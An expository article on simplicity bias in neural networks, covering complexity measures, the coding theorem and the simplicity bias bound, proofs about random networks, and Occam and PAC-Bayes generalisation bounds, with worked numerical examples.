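# Simplicity and regularity biases in neural network learning and artificial search

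## What simplicity bias is and how simplicity is measured

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning system to settle on a simple solution when many complicated ones would fit the same data. Most research on it concerns neural networks, though it may also occur in programs that search by mutation and selection, and in natural evolution.

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right outputs for a set of examples. The network's training error is the share of these examples it still gets wrong, and its test error is the share of new examples of the same kind it gets wrong. A network generalises if its test error is low. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, and a network that large can fit its examples in countless ways. Most of these fits give useless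 answers on new examples, but ordinary training usually finds one that predicts well.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that the same network can generalise from real labels and memorise random ones. They trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Without random cropping of the images or a penalty on large weights, two standard aids to generalisation, the network classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images correctly. Using both aids raised test accuracy only to 89.05%. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again. It still matched every training label, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the level expected from guessing.

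Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that networks' ability to memorise random labels counts against the idea that they predict well because they can reach only a limited set of sensible solutions. A network that can memorise noise can also reach senseless solutions, so something must make it prefer the good ones on real data. Inductive bias is the general name for whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another when both fit the data.

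The solutions that matter here are functions, meaning complete rules from inputs to outputs, rather than settings of the weights. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gave the name "parameter-function map" to the rule that takes each weight setting to the function it implements. Many settings can implement the same function, and some functions may correspond to a far larger share of the settings than others.

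### Functions of seven inputs

The same three researchers used a network small enough that its possible functions can be counted. It takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two layers of 40 units and returns a single 0 or 1. It has 2,001 weights, including the constant that each unit adds to its total. Seven binary inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so a function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one output for each combination in numerical order. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them.

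Now suppose the network sees the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 combinations. The other 64 outputs remain open, so 2^64 functions, roughly 2 × 10^19, fit the training data perfectly. Exactly one of them is right everywhere. Only about one in 220 billion gets at least 90% of the unseen cases right. A learner that picked evenly among the functions that fit would do no better than chance, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*

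Counting also shows how rare simple functions are. A description of a function is a string of bits, and each description picks out at most one function. There are 2^119 − 1 strings of 118 bits or fewer, but 2^128 functions. So fewer than one function in 500 has a description that saves 10 bits or more, and at most one in about 500,000 has a description that saves 20. Almost all of these functions are complex, meaning that they can't be specified by anything much shorter than the full list of their outputs. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation if a network keeps producing functions with short descriptions.

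### Measures of simplicity

The counting argument works for any language of description, but it does not determine which functions are simple. The standard theoretical measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the object. No procedure can compute it for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits, but then that string would have a short description, which is a contradiction. Compression programs give only upper limits on Kolmogorov complexity.

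The other drawback is that a string's complexity depends on the programming language. Switching between general-purpose languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. This hardly matters for very long strings, but for a string of 128 bits the translator may well be longer than the string, which makes the bound uninformative. A language could even make a patternless string "simple" by having a one-letter command for it. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that no fact about which individual models are simple holds across all encodings, although ordinary languages do give similar results in the obvious cases.

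In practice researchers use stand-ins. Lempel-Ziv complexity is based on a compression method that splits a string, from left to right, into stretches that have not occurred before, and counts them. Valle Pérez and colleagues average the counts from reading forwards and backwards, then multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length (7 in this case). The measure is quick to compute and detects repetition well, but it misses other kinds of pattern. For example, a short program can generate the digits of pi, but they score about the same as a random string. The score also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. Entropy is a cruder measure that depends only on the proportions of 0s and 1s. The string 010101… has the highest possible entropy, even though it represents a function that just copies its last input.

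A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, average this count over all inputs and divide by the number of bits, which gives a score between 0 and 1. A function that depends on only *k* of *n* bits cannot score above *k*/*n*. The critical sample ratio is a coarser measure, defined as the share of inputs that have at least one close neighbour with a different output.

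The remaining measures of this kind split a function into simple components, such as waves or polynomials. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluate a two-input network on a grid of points, treat the result as a greyscale picture and break it into waves. Their complexity score is the average frequency of the waves, weighted by their strength, so rapidly varying functions score higher than smooth ones. Replacing the waves with polynomials of increasing degree gives a similar score, since a straight line needs only degree 1 and each further bend needs a higher degree. For functions of binary inputs, the degree is the largest number of inputs that have to be multiplied together to write the function as a polynomial.

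These measures often agree, but not always. Parity is the function that returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. A very short program can produce its outputs by starting with the string 0 and, seven times, appending a copy with every bit reversed. Yet flipping any one of its inputs always changes the output, so parity has the highest possible sensitivity, about twice that of a random function. It is also complex by a measure that Valle Pérez and colleagues borrow from circuit design, the size of the smallest formula written as a list of alternatives. Parity needs 64 alternatives, each of which mentions all seven inputs. The values below, calculated from the definitions, show how far the measures can diverge. Majority is the function that returns 1 when at least four inputs are 1.

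| Function of seven inputs | Shortest program | Entropy | Sensitivity | Critical sample ratio | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | very short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the last input | very short | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | short | 1 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 7 |
| Parity | short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Typical random function | about 128 bits | about 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.99 | usually 7 |

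Copying one input is as complex as parity when measured by critical sample ratio, and majority is as complex as parity when measured by degree. According to Bhattamishra and colleagues, functions of low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity. The converse is false, because parity has a short program but high sensitivity.

Majority also shows why the highest degree is a fragile score. Most of the function's weight is on low-degree terms, but a small remainder raises the maximum to 7. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, therefore use an "effective degree" in which each term counts in proportion to the size of its coefficient. They compute it along straight lines between pairs of data points, because fitting a polynomial to every dimension of an image at once is infeasible. They start from the view that the field still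 lacks a broadly applicable measure of simplicity. Teney and colleagues found that frequency, polynomial order and compressibility are correlated across random networks, but that none of these scores captured the visible differences between the patterns produced by networks with different kinds of unit.

Other measures are based on the weights, and the most common is the norm, which is their overall size. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions it responds to, and "effective rank" discounts directions it barely responds to. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reviews a line of work, beginning with Huh and colleagues in 2021, that treats solutions with low effective rank as simple. Another measure is the number of active units, which are those with weights appreciably different from zero. A network can have many active units but low rank. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026)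 describes such a case in networks whose layers only multiply and add, where all the hidden units are active during training while their weights grow along one direction at a time. Parity seems simple by both measures, because a network can compute it from the sum of the inputs, which is a single direction, with seven units in one hidden layer.

Measures based on weights can change even when the function doesn't. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out changes the norm but leaves the function the same. The smallest norm that suffices for a function avoids this problem, and Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that it tracks program length. The theorem covers networks that apply the same layers in a loop and store each weight to a fixed precision. For a function of Kolmogorov complexity *K*, the smallest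 norm (suitably scaled) approaches *K*/log₂*K* as *K* grows. The logarithm appears because a non-zero weight carries information mainly through its position, and the number of bits needed to specify a position grows logarithmically with the number of possible positions. The theorem concerns the best possible network for very complex functions. It does not establish that training finds that network, and it is of little use for strings of 128 bits.

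### Regularity

Much of the evidence from evolution and engineering concerns shapes and designs, where researchers speak of regularity more often than program length. Regularity is symmetry, repetition or other structure that allows a short description of an object. An object is symmetric if some change leaves it the same. For example, shuffling the seven inputs doesn't change the output of parity or majority, because only the number of 1s matters. That number ranges from 0 to 7, so eight bits specify any function with this symmetry, and only 256 of the 2^128 possible functions have it. An arbitrary function needs 128 bits.

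Repetition saves bits in the same way. The outputs of a function that ignores its first input are one 64-bit block written twice, so the block plus the instruction "repeat" describes them. A network's layers can also repeat. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) translates simple programs into networks, and a loop becomes a run of identical layers. A very deep network then has a short description, because the repeated layers can be written once with an exponent for the number of repeats.

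### Three separate claims

The statement that networks are "biased towards simplicity" can mean any of three things, which need different evidence.

Simplicity bias may mean only that a system reaches simple outcomes more often than a uniform random choice would. Testing for it requires a measure of simplicity, a baseline, and a count of how often simple outcomes occur. A system with this bias can still produce mostly complex outcomes. Suppose each function with a 20-bit description were a million times as likely as each function with a 100-bit description. There are up to 2^80, or about 10^24, times as many functions with 100-bit descriptions, so the system would still almost always produce something complex. Typical outcomes are simple only if probability falls very steeply as complexity increases. The coding theorem, a result about random inputs to fixed rules, gives a reason to expect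 a fall about that steep.

A stronger claim identifies the source of the bias, which could be the architecture (the arrangement of units and the rule that each unit applies), the training method, or the data. Mingard and colleagues attribute the performance of networks to all three. Finding the source requires changing one of them while holding the others fixed. Teney and colleagues object that earlier studies of trained networks did not separate the effects of architecture and training, so they examine untrained networks with random weights. This can reveal a bias in the architecture, but it cannot rule out a contribution from training. The random-label experiment held the architecture and training method fixed and changed only the labels, so it shows that good prediction requires structure in the data but not what those two contribute.

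The most ambitious claim is that the bias explains the outcome, usually that networks predict well because they prefer simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the literature draws this conclusion too quickly. Classical learning theory has a theorem linking simplicity to prediction, but it concerns the whole set of functions available to the learner. If that set is limited enough, training error is a reliable guide to test error, even when every function in the set is complicated. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for a preference among individual functions. The explanation also needs the premise that the functions worth learning are simple by the same measure as the functions the learner prefers, and calling the preference "Occam's razor" does not establish that premise.

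Parity is simple when measured by program length, since its program is among the shortest there are, but complex when measured by sensitivity, since its sensitivity is the highest possible. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, are biased towards functions of low sensitivity, and earlier experiments had found that transformers struggle to generalise on parity.

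## Why random inputs to a fixed rule tend to give simple outputs

A monkey hitting typewriter keys at random will almost certainly never produce the 1,000 digits 010101… On a machine with 50 keys, any particular 1,000-character text has a probability of 1/50^1000. The digits are much more likely if the monkey types into a computer that runs the text as a program. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) point out in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* that the 21-character program "print '01' 500 times;" produces the same digits. The monkey types this program with a probability of 1/50^21, which is only about 1 in 5 × 10^35 but roughly 10^1663 times the chance of typing the digits directly. The computer doesn't make a patternless text more likely, because the shortest program that prints it has to contain the text itself.

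A neural network with random weights is like the monkey at the computer. The weights correspond to the typing, the architecture to the computer, and the function the network implements to the output.

### Algorithmic probability and the coding theorem

Ray Solomonoff formalised this idea around 1960. He considered a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and fed it coin tosses as its program. The algorithmic probability of a string is the probability that the computer prints the string and halts. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so that the computer can tell where a program ends. A particular program of *l* bits then comes up with probability 2^(−*l*), and the algorithmic probability of a string *x* is the sum over all programs *p* that print it:

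*P*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*)

The shortest of these programs has length *K*(*x*), the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, and contributes 2^(−*K*(*x*)) to the sum. So *P*(*x*) is at least that large. But *x* also has infinitely many longer programs, which might together contribute far more. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that they do not. His result is the coding theorem:

2^(−*K*(*x*)) ≤ *P*(*x*) ≤ *c* × 2^(−*K*(*x*))

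The factor *c* depends on the computer but not on *x*. *P*(*x*) therefore halves, more or less, with every extra bit of complexity.

The upper limit holds because a string that many programs print must also have a short program. The key step, stated by Banerjee (2026) in *A Geometric Coding Theorem*, is that if *k* programs of length *n* print *x*, then a program of about *n* − log₂*k* bits prints it too. For example, if 1,024 programs of 50 bits print *x*, so does a program of 40 bits plus a constant. The shorter program can consist of a fixed search routine and a code. The routine runs all programs side by side and tallies the probability each output has collected so far, and the code identifies *x* among the outputs with large tallies. The code can be short because the probabilities add up to at most 1, so few outputs can have large tallies.

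Switching to another universal computer changes the probabilities by at most a constant factor. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* equates this factor with the probability of guessing the program that translates between the two computers.

### The simplicity bias bound

Few natural or engineered systems are universal computers. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived a weaker result for ordinary maps. A map here is any rule *f* that assigns an output to each of a finite set of inputs by a calculation that always ends. If all inputs are equally likely, the probability *P*(*x*) of an output *x* is the share of inputs that lead to it. They showed that a probable output must have a short description.

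1. Write a program that runs through every input, applies *f* and tabulates how often each output occurs. Given *f* and the number of inputs *n*, this program has a fixed length, however long the table turns out to be.
2. Use the table to assign each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for more frequent outputs. A standard method from information theory needs about 1 + log₂(1/*P*(*x*)) bits. An output that an eighth of all inputs produce gets 4 bits, and one that a millionth of them produce gets about 21.
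3. The program and the codeword together specify *x*. So *K*(*x*|*f*,*n*), the length of the shortest description of *x* when *f* and *n* are already given, is at most log₂(1/*P*(*x*)) plus a constant. Rearranging this gives *P*(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*K*(*x*|*f*,*n*) + constant).
4. If *f* and *n* themselves have short descriptions, including them adds little, and *K*(*x*|*f*,*n*) is close to *K*(*x*). The limit then depends on the output and hardly at all on the details of the map.
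5. Replace *K*(*x*) with a computable estimate *K̃*(*x*), such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and let two constants absorb the errors.

The result is the simplicity bias bound:

*P*(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*aK̃*(*x*) − *b*)

The first three steps amount to a theorem, apart from the unknown constant. The fourth is justified only when the outputs are much more complex than the map. Dingle and colleagues call the final formula an ansatz, a working assumption that tests have to support.

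The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on the output. By default *b* is 0. The ceiling is expected to drop to about 1/*N* at the highest complexity, where *N* is the number of possible outputs, which gives an estimate for *a* of roughly log₂*N* divided by the highest value of *K̃*. A rough count of the outputs is therefore enough to predict how steeply the ceiling falls.

### Conditions, and maps that violate them

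The prediction holds only when there are many more inputs than outputs. A rule that reverses the order of the bits in a string gives each input its own output, so all outputs are equally likely whatever their complexity. There must also be many outputs, because otherwise the unknown constants outweigh the differences in complexity. In a model of how RNA molecules fold, for example, the bias is clear for molecules of 55 units but much less clear for those of about 10.

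The map must also be nonlinear. Suppose each output bit shows whether a certain set of input bits contains an odd number of 1s, which is a linear rule in binary arithmetic. If two inputs give the same output, flipping the bits where they differ doesn't change the output for any other input either. So every output that occurs comes from the same number of inputs, and there is no bias.

A complicated map can strongly favour some outputs without favouring simple ones. Dingle and colleagues filled a 32 × 32 grid with random choices of +1 and −1, multiplied it by strings of 32 bits, and recorded whether each of the 32 results was negative. Over half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The grid contains 1,024 random bits, far more than any output, so its particular random entries determine which outputs are common.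 Dingle and colleagues then built grids in which each row was the row above shifted by one place. A bias towards simple outputs appeared, but only when the first row had a simple pattern.

In the parameter-function map, a neural network's weights are the input, and only its architecture belongs to the rule. The random grid is different because it looks like a layer whose weights are fixed as part of the rule. An architecture such as "two layers of 40 units" has a short description, and many weight settings give the same function. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) therefore state in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the parameter-function map meets the conditions.

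The remaining condition rules out pseudorandom outputs, which only look patternless. The digits of pi are an example because 158 characters of C code print the first 2,400 of them, according to *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013). If a map often produced such digits, a compression program would score a common output as complex, and the output would appear to break the bound.

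### Simple outputs that are rare

In the coding theorem, a simple string is always fairly probable because its short program is among the possible inputs. The inputs to ordinary maps are not programs in a general-purpose language, so a simple output may require a very unusual input. For these maps, the bound is therefore only an upper limit on an output's probability, which means that complex outputs must be rare but simple ones can be common or rare.

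In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) examined simple outputs that rarely occur. They compared two symmetrical shapes of a 15-unit RNA molecule, both with an estimated complexity of 21.4 bits, and found that one was about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer shape has several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form, and only specially ordered sequences fold into it.

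Their general explanation relies on the fact that an input can be described by giving its output and then its position in the list of all inputs with that output. If the output is simple and the list is short, this description is short, so the input can't be a typical random string. If an output's probability is Δ bits below the ceiling (lower by a factor of 2^Δ), each of its inputs can be compressed by at least about Δ bits. Only about one input in 2^Δ is that compressible, so all outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), up to an unknown constant factor. For Δ = 10 this is 1 in 512, ignoring the constant. A random input will therefore usually give an output fairly near the ceiling, even if most possible outputs lie far below it.

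Dingle and colleagues tested this on maps small enough to try every input. Accounting for the complexity of the inputs made the probabilities much easier to predict for RNA and for a finite-state transducer, one of the weakest kinds of computing machine. It helped less for a perceptron, a single-unit network.

### Tests on dynamical systems

One of the 2018 tests used a dynamical system, which is a rule that determines how a state changes over time. The system was a set of nine equations with 15 parameters that modeled the daily rhythm in living cells. Dingle and colleagues drew a million random parameter settings and recorded, at 50 moments, whether the concentration of the final product was rising or falling. Half of the settings led to 2% of the outputs, and most draws gave outputs whose probability was within a factor of 10 to 100 of the ceiling. They predicted the ceiling's steepness,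 set by *a*, from the number of outputs and the highest complexity, but fitted its height, set by *b*, to the data.

The logistic map is a harder case because it is famous for producing chaos. It repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with *μx*(1 − *x*). In *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems*, Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024) drew a million random pairs of starting value and *μ*. They discarded the first 50 steps and turned the next 25 into bits, writing 1 for values of at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They then narrowed the range of *μ* towards 4, where almost every starting value leads to chaos. The table shows their fitted slopes, converted so that 1 is the predicted steepness.

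| Range of *μ* | Steepness of the fitted ceiling | Mean complexity of the outputs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.6 | 10.3 |
| 3.57 to 4 | 0.1 | 14.1 |
| exactly 4 | about 0 | 16.4 |
| Random strings, for comparison | | 16.2 |

Dingle and colleagues describe the agreement over the full range as remarkable, though the fitted ceiling is clearly less steep than the predicted one. Part of the bias is unsurprising, because the values settle on one side of 0.5 up to a *μ* of about 3.3, so roughly four fifths of the range gives a simple string of 25 identical bits. The more interesting finding is that the ceiling falls roughly exponentially across the other strings, but Dingle and colleagues stress that they have not proved that this pattern comes from the argument behind the coding theorem.

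A complex string is less likely to appear than a simple one, but there are far more complex strings. If each string of complexity *r* has a probability of about 2^(−*r*), the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. The logistic map comes close to this when *μ* ranges from 3 to 4. Its simple rule can produce complex outputs because the complexity comes from the inputs. A random starting value with *d* decimal places carries about 3.3*d* bits of information.

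At *μ* = 4 the logistic map behaves like the doubling map, which doubles a number and drops the part before the decimal point. The bits recorded from the doubling map are successive binary digits of the starting number, so a random start gives a random string. The nonlinearity condition excludes the doubling map, because copying digits is a linear rule in binary arithmetic. But the logistic map at *μ* = 4 has a short, nonlinear formula and far more starting values than 25-bit outputs, so it appears to meet the listed conditions, and it still has almost no bias. This doesn't violate the bound, which is only an upper limit that nearly equal probabilities stay below. Dingle and colleagues conclude that a bias also requires the map to lose much of the information in its random inputs.

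Noise can produce simplicity bias or remove it, depending on its strength. Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map*, fixed *μ* and added a random number at every step of the map. At *μ* = 3 without noise, every starting value leads to the same fixed point, so the outputs vary too little to show any relation between complexity and probability. Moderate noise produced many different strings, with simple ones more common. Strong noise makes the bits almost independent, and the bias disappears.

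### Proofs about random networks

The logistic map at *μ* = 4 exposes a gap in the general argument. The bound implies that a strongly biased map's common outputs must be simple, but it does not establish that any particular map is biased. Mingard and colleagues make this point about neural networks, and their 2019 paper shows that the perceptron is biased. A perceptron without a threshold multiplies each input by a weight and returns 1 if the sum of the products is above zero. Let *t* be the number of input combinations, out of 2^*n*, for which it returns 1. They prove that every value of *t* from 0 to 2^*n* − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−*n*), as long as positive and negative weights are equally likely.

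To prove it, they draw the sizes of the weights first and then the signs. The 2^*n* ways to choose the signs are equally likely, and for any given sizes, each gives a different *t*. For instance, with two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, the four choices of sign make the perceptron return 1 for none, one, two or three of the four input combinations.

For seven inputs, each value of *t* has a probability of 1/128. The only function with *t* = 0 is "always 0", so it has the full 1/128, compared with 1/2^128 if all functions were equally likely. Seven functions share the 1/128 for *t* = 1, and far more share it for *t* = 64. Individual functions with few 1s, or few 0s, are therefore much more probable on average. This is a bias towards low entropy, which is only one kind of simplicity. When Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million perceptrons, they also found a bias among functions with the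 same *t*. The seven most common functions with *t* = 64 were those that copy a single input. These have the highest possible entropy, so the theorem does not explain why they are common.

Depth strengthens the bias towards low entropy. The same paper proves this for infinitely wide networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Adding a layer never raises the average entropy of the function, and it lowers the average unless the inputs are indistinguishable in direction. The proof covers networks whose units have either no added constants or sufficiently variable ones. With very many layers, the bias towards simplicity becomes so strong that two functions that ignore their input, "always 0" and "always 1", take up almost all the probability, about half each.

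In *Why AI works*, Fink (2026) found a similar pattern in networks of logical functions. Each layer has *k* nodes, and each node applies a randomly chosen logical function to all *k* values from the layer below. A final node gives the output. With two variables and one layer, there are 16^3 = 4,096 ways to choose the functions, and 680 of them make the network always return 0. That is 16.6%, compared with 6.25% for a single random function. With two layers the share is 24.9%. This happens because random functions often merge inputs. Once two inputs produce the same *k* values in some layer, they produce the same values in every later layer.

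As layers accumulate, every possible number of 1s in the output table first becomes roughly equally likely, much as in the perceptron theorem. Later, most of the probability shifts to the two constant functions. With six variables, "always 1" has a probability of 0.001 after nine layers and 0.484 after 243. Fink suggests this may explain why neural networks favour simple functions. But a function's probability in the model depends only on how many 1s its table contains, so parity is exactly as likely as copying a single input. The model captures a loss of distinctions with depth, but the preference for smooth or repetitive functions must come from something else, such as the weighted sums that real units compute.

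De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) used those weighted sums in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*. They studied very wide networks with random weights that sort strings of *n* bits into two classes, and asked how many bits one has to flip to change the class. For a function chosen evenly from all possible functions, one well-chosen flip is usually enough, and flipping bits at random takes two flips on average. For a random ReLU network with large *n*, they proved that:

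- the nearest string in the other class is on average at least √(*n*/(2π ln *n*)) flips away;
- the average number of random flips needed grows in proportion to *n*, and simulations put it at about *n*/3.

For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, changing the sign of the network's output takes about 4 well-chosen pixel flips or about 260 random ones. This is because a wide network gives nearly the same output for similar inputs. A single flip changes the output by a random amount whose variance is at most about 4/*n* of the output's variance. If the changes are roughly independent, their variances add up, and it takes about *n*/4 flips or more to change the output's sign.

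Parity changes whenever any one input bit is flipped. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of a random network computing parity shrinks exponentially with the number of input bits, *n*, even though parity has a short program. This is the clearest proven case of a simple output whose probability is far below the ceiling. It shows that random networks tend to compute functions that are insensitive to small input changes, which are a narrower class than functions with short programs.

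The proof treats the network as infinitely wide, so its outputs follow a known bell-shaped distribution. In simulations with hidden layers as wide as the input, the results matched the formula from about 100 inputs upwards. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found close agreement between this distribution and real networks with layers of 784 units, but only for the labels of ten images at a time. For some other kinds of unit, such as tanh units, the number of flips grows in the same way with *n* but can shrink exponentially with the number of layers. A deep tanh network of ordinary size might therefore have little of this bias.

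### Constants, computing time and the meaning of "random"

The general bound has the least theoretical support where researchers have tested it most directly. The proof concerns outputs much more complex than the map, but a program that runs even a small neural network would probably take more than 128 bits. The proof therefore guarantees almost nothing for the 128-bit functions of seven inputs. It also doesn't cover Lempel-Ziv complexity, which can differ greatly from the true complexity. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not yet fully explain why the bound works for small systems. The bound is better regarded as an empirical regularity that the coding theorem suggested.

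Neural networks also differ from universal computers in computing time. A universal computer may run a short program for as long as it takes, whereas a network with a fixed number of layers performs the same limited number of operations on every input, and some functions with short programs may need far more. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, proposed in 2002, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A 100-bit program that needs 2^50 steps then scores 150, and a 130-bit program that needs 2^10 steps scores 140, so the longer program counts as simpler. Unlike algorithmic probability, the speed prior gives predictions that a computer can calculate, although they are less accurate in theory. It suits a network with limited computing time better, but it doesn't resolve the problem of parity. The speed prior favours parity because it has a short, fast program, yet wide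 random networks almost never compute it.

All these results assume random inputs, and the strength of the bias depends on their distribution. Fixing *μ* at 4 removed the bias from the logistic map without changing the rule. In the perceptron, Gaussian and uniform weights give the same distribution of *t*, but Gaussian weights give a stronger bias toward simple functions among those with equal *t*.

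Training departs further from random weights, because it chooses the weights in response to data. De Palma and colleagues trained 400 networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits in 784-bit images. For random strings, the average number of bit flips needed to change the class stayed close to the 4.3 predicted for untrained networks. For real images it was much larger. In a further set of 20 networks, it averaged 10.5 for test images classified correctly and 2.3 for those classified incorrectly. The property therefore persisted after training on this task, but it need not persist on others. For example, if a network is trained to return the last bit of its input, flipping that bit always changes the class.

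## When a preference for simple functions leads to correct predictions

A preference for simple functions improves predictions only when the correct function is simple in the way the learner prefers. Suppose again that a learner has seen 64 of the 128 outputs of a seven-input function. For any unseen combination of inputs, half of the functions that fit those 64 outputs return 1 and half return 0. So if all functions are equally likely to be correct, every learner gets 50% of the unseen cases right on average, including one that always picks the most complicated function that fits.

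According to the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, a learner that beats chance on some targets (the functions it is supposed to learn) must do worse than chance on others, so its average performance over all possible targets is no better than chance. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) object that almost all of these targets are patternless, and nobody could learn them. They also prove that if labels are random, then with very high probability no classifier whose description is much shorter than the list of labels can fit them appreciably better than guessing.

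The wrong kind of simplicity bias can be worse than none. For example, a learner might give each unseen combination the label of the nearest one it has seen, where distance is the number of inputs that differ. With 64 examples chosen at random, more than 99% of unseen combinations have a seen neighbour one flip away. If the target copies a single input, most flips don't change the label, and the learner gets about 86% of the unseen cases right. If the target is parity, which a bias towards short programs would have favoured, every flip changes the label, and the learner gets more than 99% of the unseen cases wrong.

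### The Occam bound

Learning theory can quantify the benefit of a well-matched bias. We assume that the *m* training examples come independently from the same source as the future cases. Before seeing the examples, we give each function *f* a weight *P*(*f*), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The weight could be the probability that a random network implements *f*, or 2^(−*l*) if *f* has an *l*-bit description in a code where no description is the beginning of another.

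1. Take one function with a true error rate of ε. It gets a random example right with probability 1 − ε, so it fits all *m* examples with probability (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*).
2. Allow each function a failure probability of δ × *P*(*f*). If ε is above (ln(1/*P*(*f*)) + ln(1/δ))/*m*, then e^(−ε*m*) is below δ × *P*(*f*). A function this bad therefore has less than its allowed chance of fitting every example by luck.
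3. Add up these chances over all functions. Because the weights sum to at most 1, the total is at most δ.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all *m* examples satisfies the Occam bound:

error(*f*) ≤ (ln(1/*P*(*f*)) + ln(1/δ))/*m*

For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a function with a 20-bit description has an error of at most (13.9 + 4.6)/1,000, or about 1.8%. For 100 bits the limit is 7.4%. For 1,000 bits it is about 70%, or 50% without the approximation in step 1, and neither limit is better than the 50% error of tossing a coin. A 1,000-bit description is long enough to store all 1,000 labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the function has captured a pattern.

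The bound covers all functions at once, so it doesn't matter how the learner found *f* or how many other functions it could have expressed. But a function with a large weight may not fit the data. There are at most 2^20 functions with 20-bit descriptions, so the chance that any of them fits 1,000 random two-way labels is at most 2^(−980). This is why the bound doesn't contradict the no free lunch theorem. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the bound also distinguishes the two cases in the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues, because a network that has learned real labels can have a short description and one that has memorised random labels can't.

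A looser version covers functions that make some training errors:

error(*f*) ≤ training error + √((ln(1/*P*(*f*)) + ln(1/δ))/(2*m*))

In the 20-bit example, this allows the true error to be up to 9.6 percentage points above the training error. The allowed gap still depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. Goldblum and colleagues imagine an engineer who compares 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and picks the best. With 99% probability, that model's error on new data is within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-out examples.

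### Guess and check as a search through a short list

Guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, shows how a biased prior can take the place of a restricted set of functions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) write *P*(*S*) for the probability that random weights fit the whole training set *S*. It is the sum of *P*(*f*), the probability that random weights produce the function *f*, over all functions that fit. Guess and check returns a fitting function *f* with probability *P*(*f*)/*P*(*S*), so a function that was a million times as probable as another before training is still a million times as probable afterwards, if both fit the data.

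Berchenko (2024) and Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) explained why guess and check can predict well, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises the argument. Suppose a random draw implements the target with probability *p*. The target always fits the data, and any other function that fits can only end the search sooner, so guess and check needs at most 1/*p* draws on average. The draws don't depend on the data, so the learner could have listed them in advance. In effect, it picks from a list of about 1/*p* functions, however many the network can express.

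For *p* = 2^(−20), the list has about a million entries. If each has a weight of one in a million, the Occam bound for 1,000 examples is again about 1.8%. The bound does not depend on the number of weights in the network. Without a bias, if all 2^128 functions of seven inputs were equally likely, fitting 64 examples would require a list of about 2^64 draws, and each further example would double its length.

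PAC-Bayes bounds extend this reasoning to learners that choose at random among many good functions. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) They limit the average error of a function drawn from a distribution *Q*, which may depend on the data. The description length in the Occam bound gives way to the average of ln(*Q*(*f*)/*P*(*f*)), a measure of how far *Q* has moved from the prior. For guess and check, this ratio is 1/*P*(*S*) for every function that fits. The limit on the average error is therefore roughly

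(ln(1/*P*(*S*)) + ln(1/δ))/*m*

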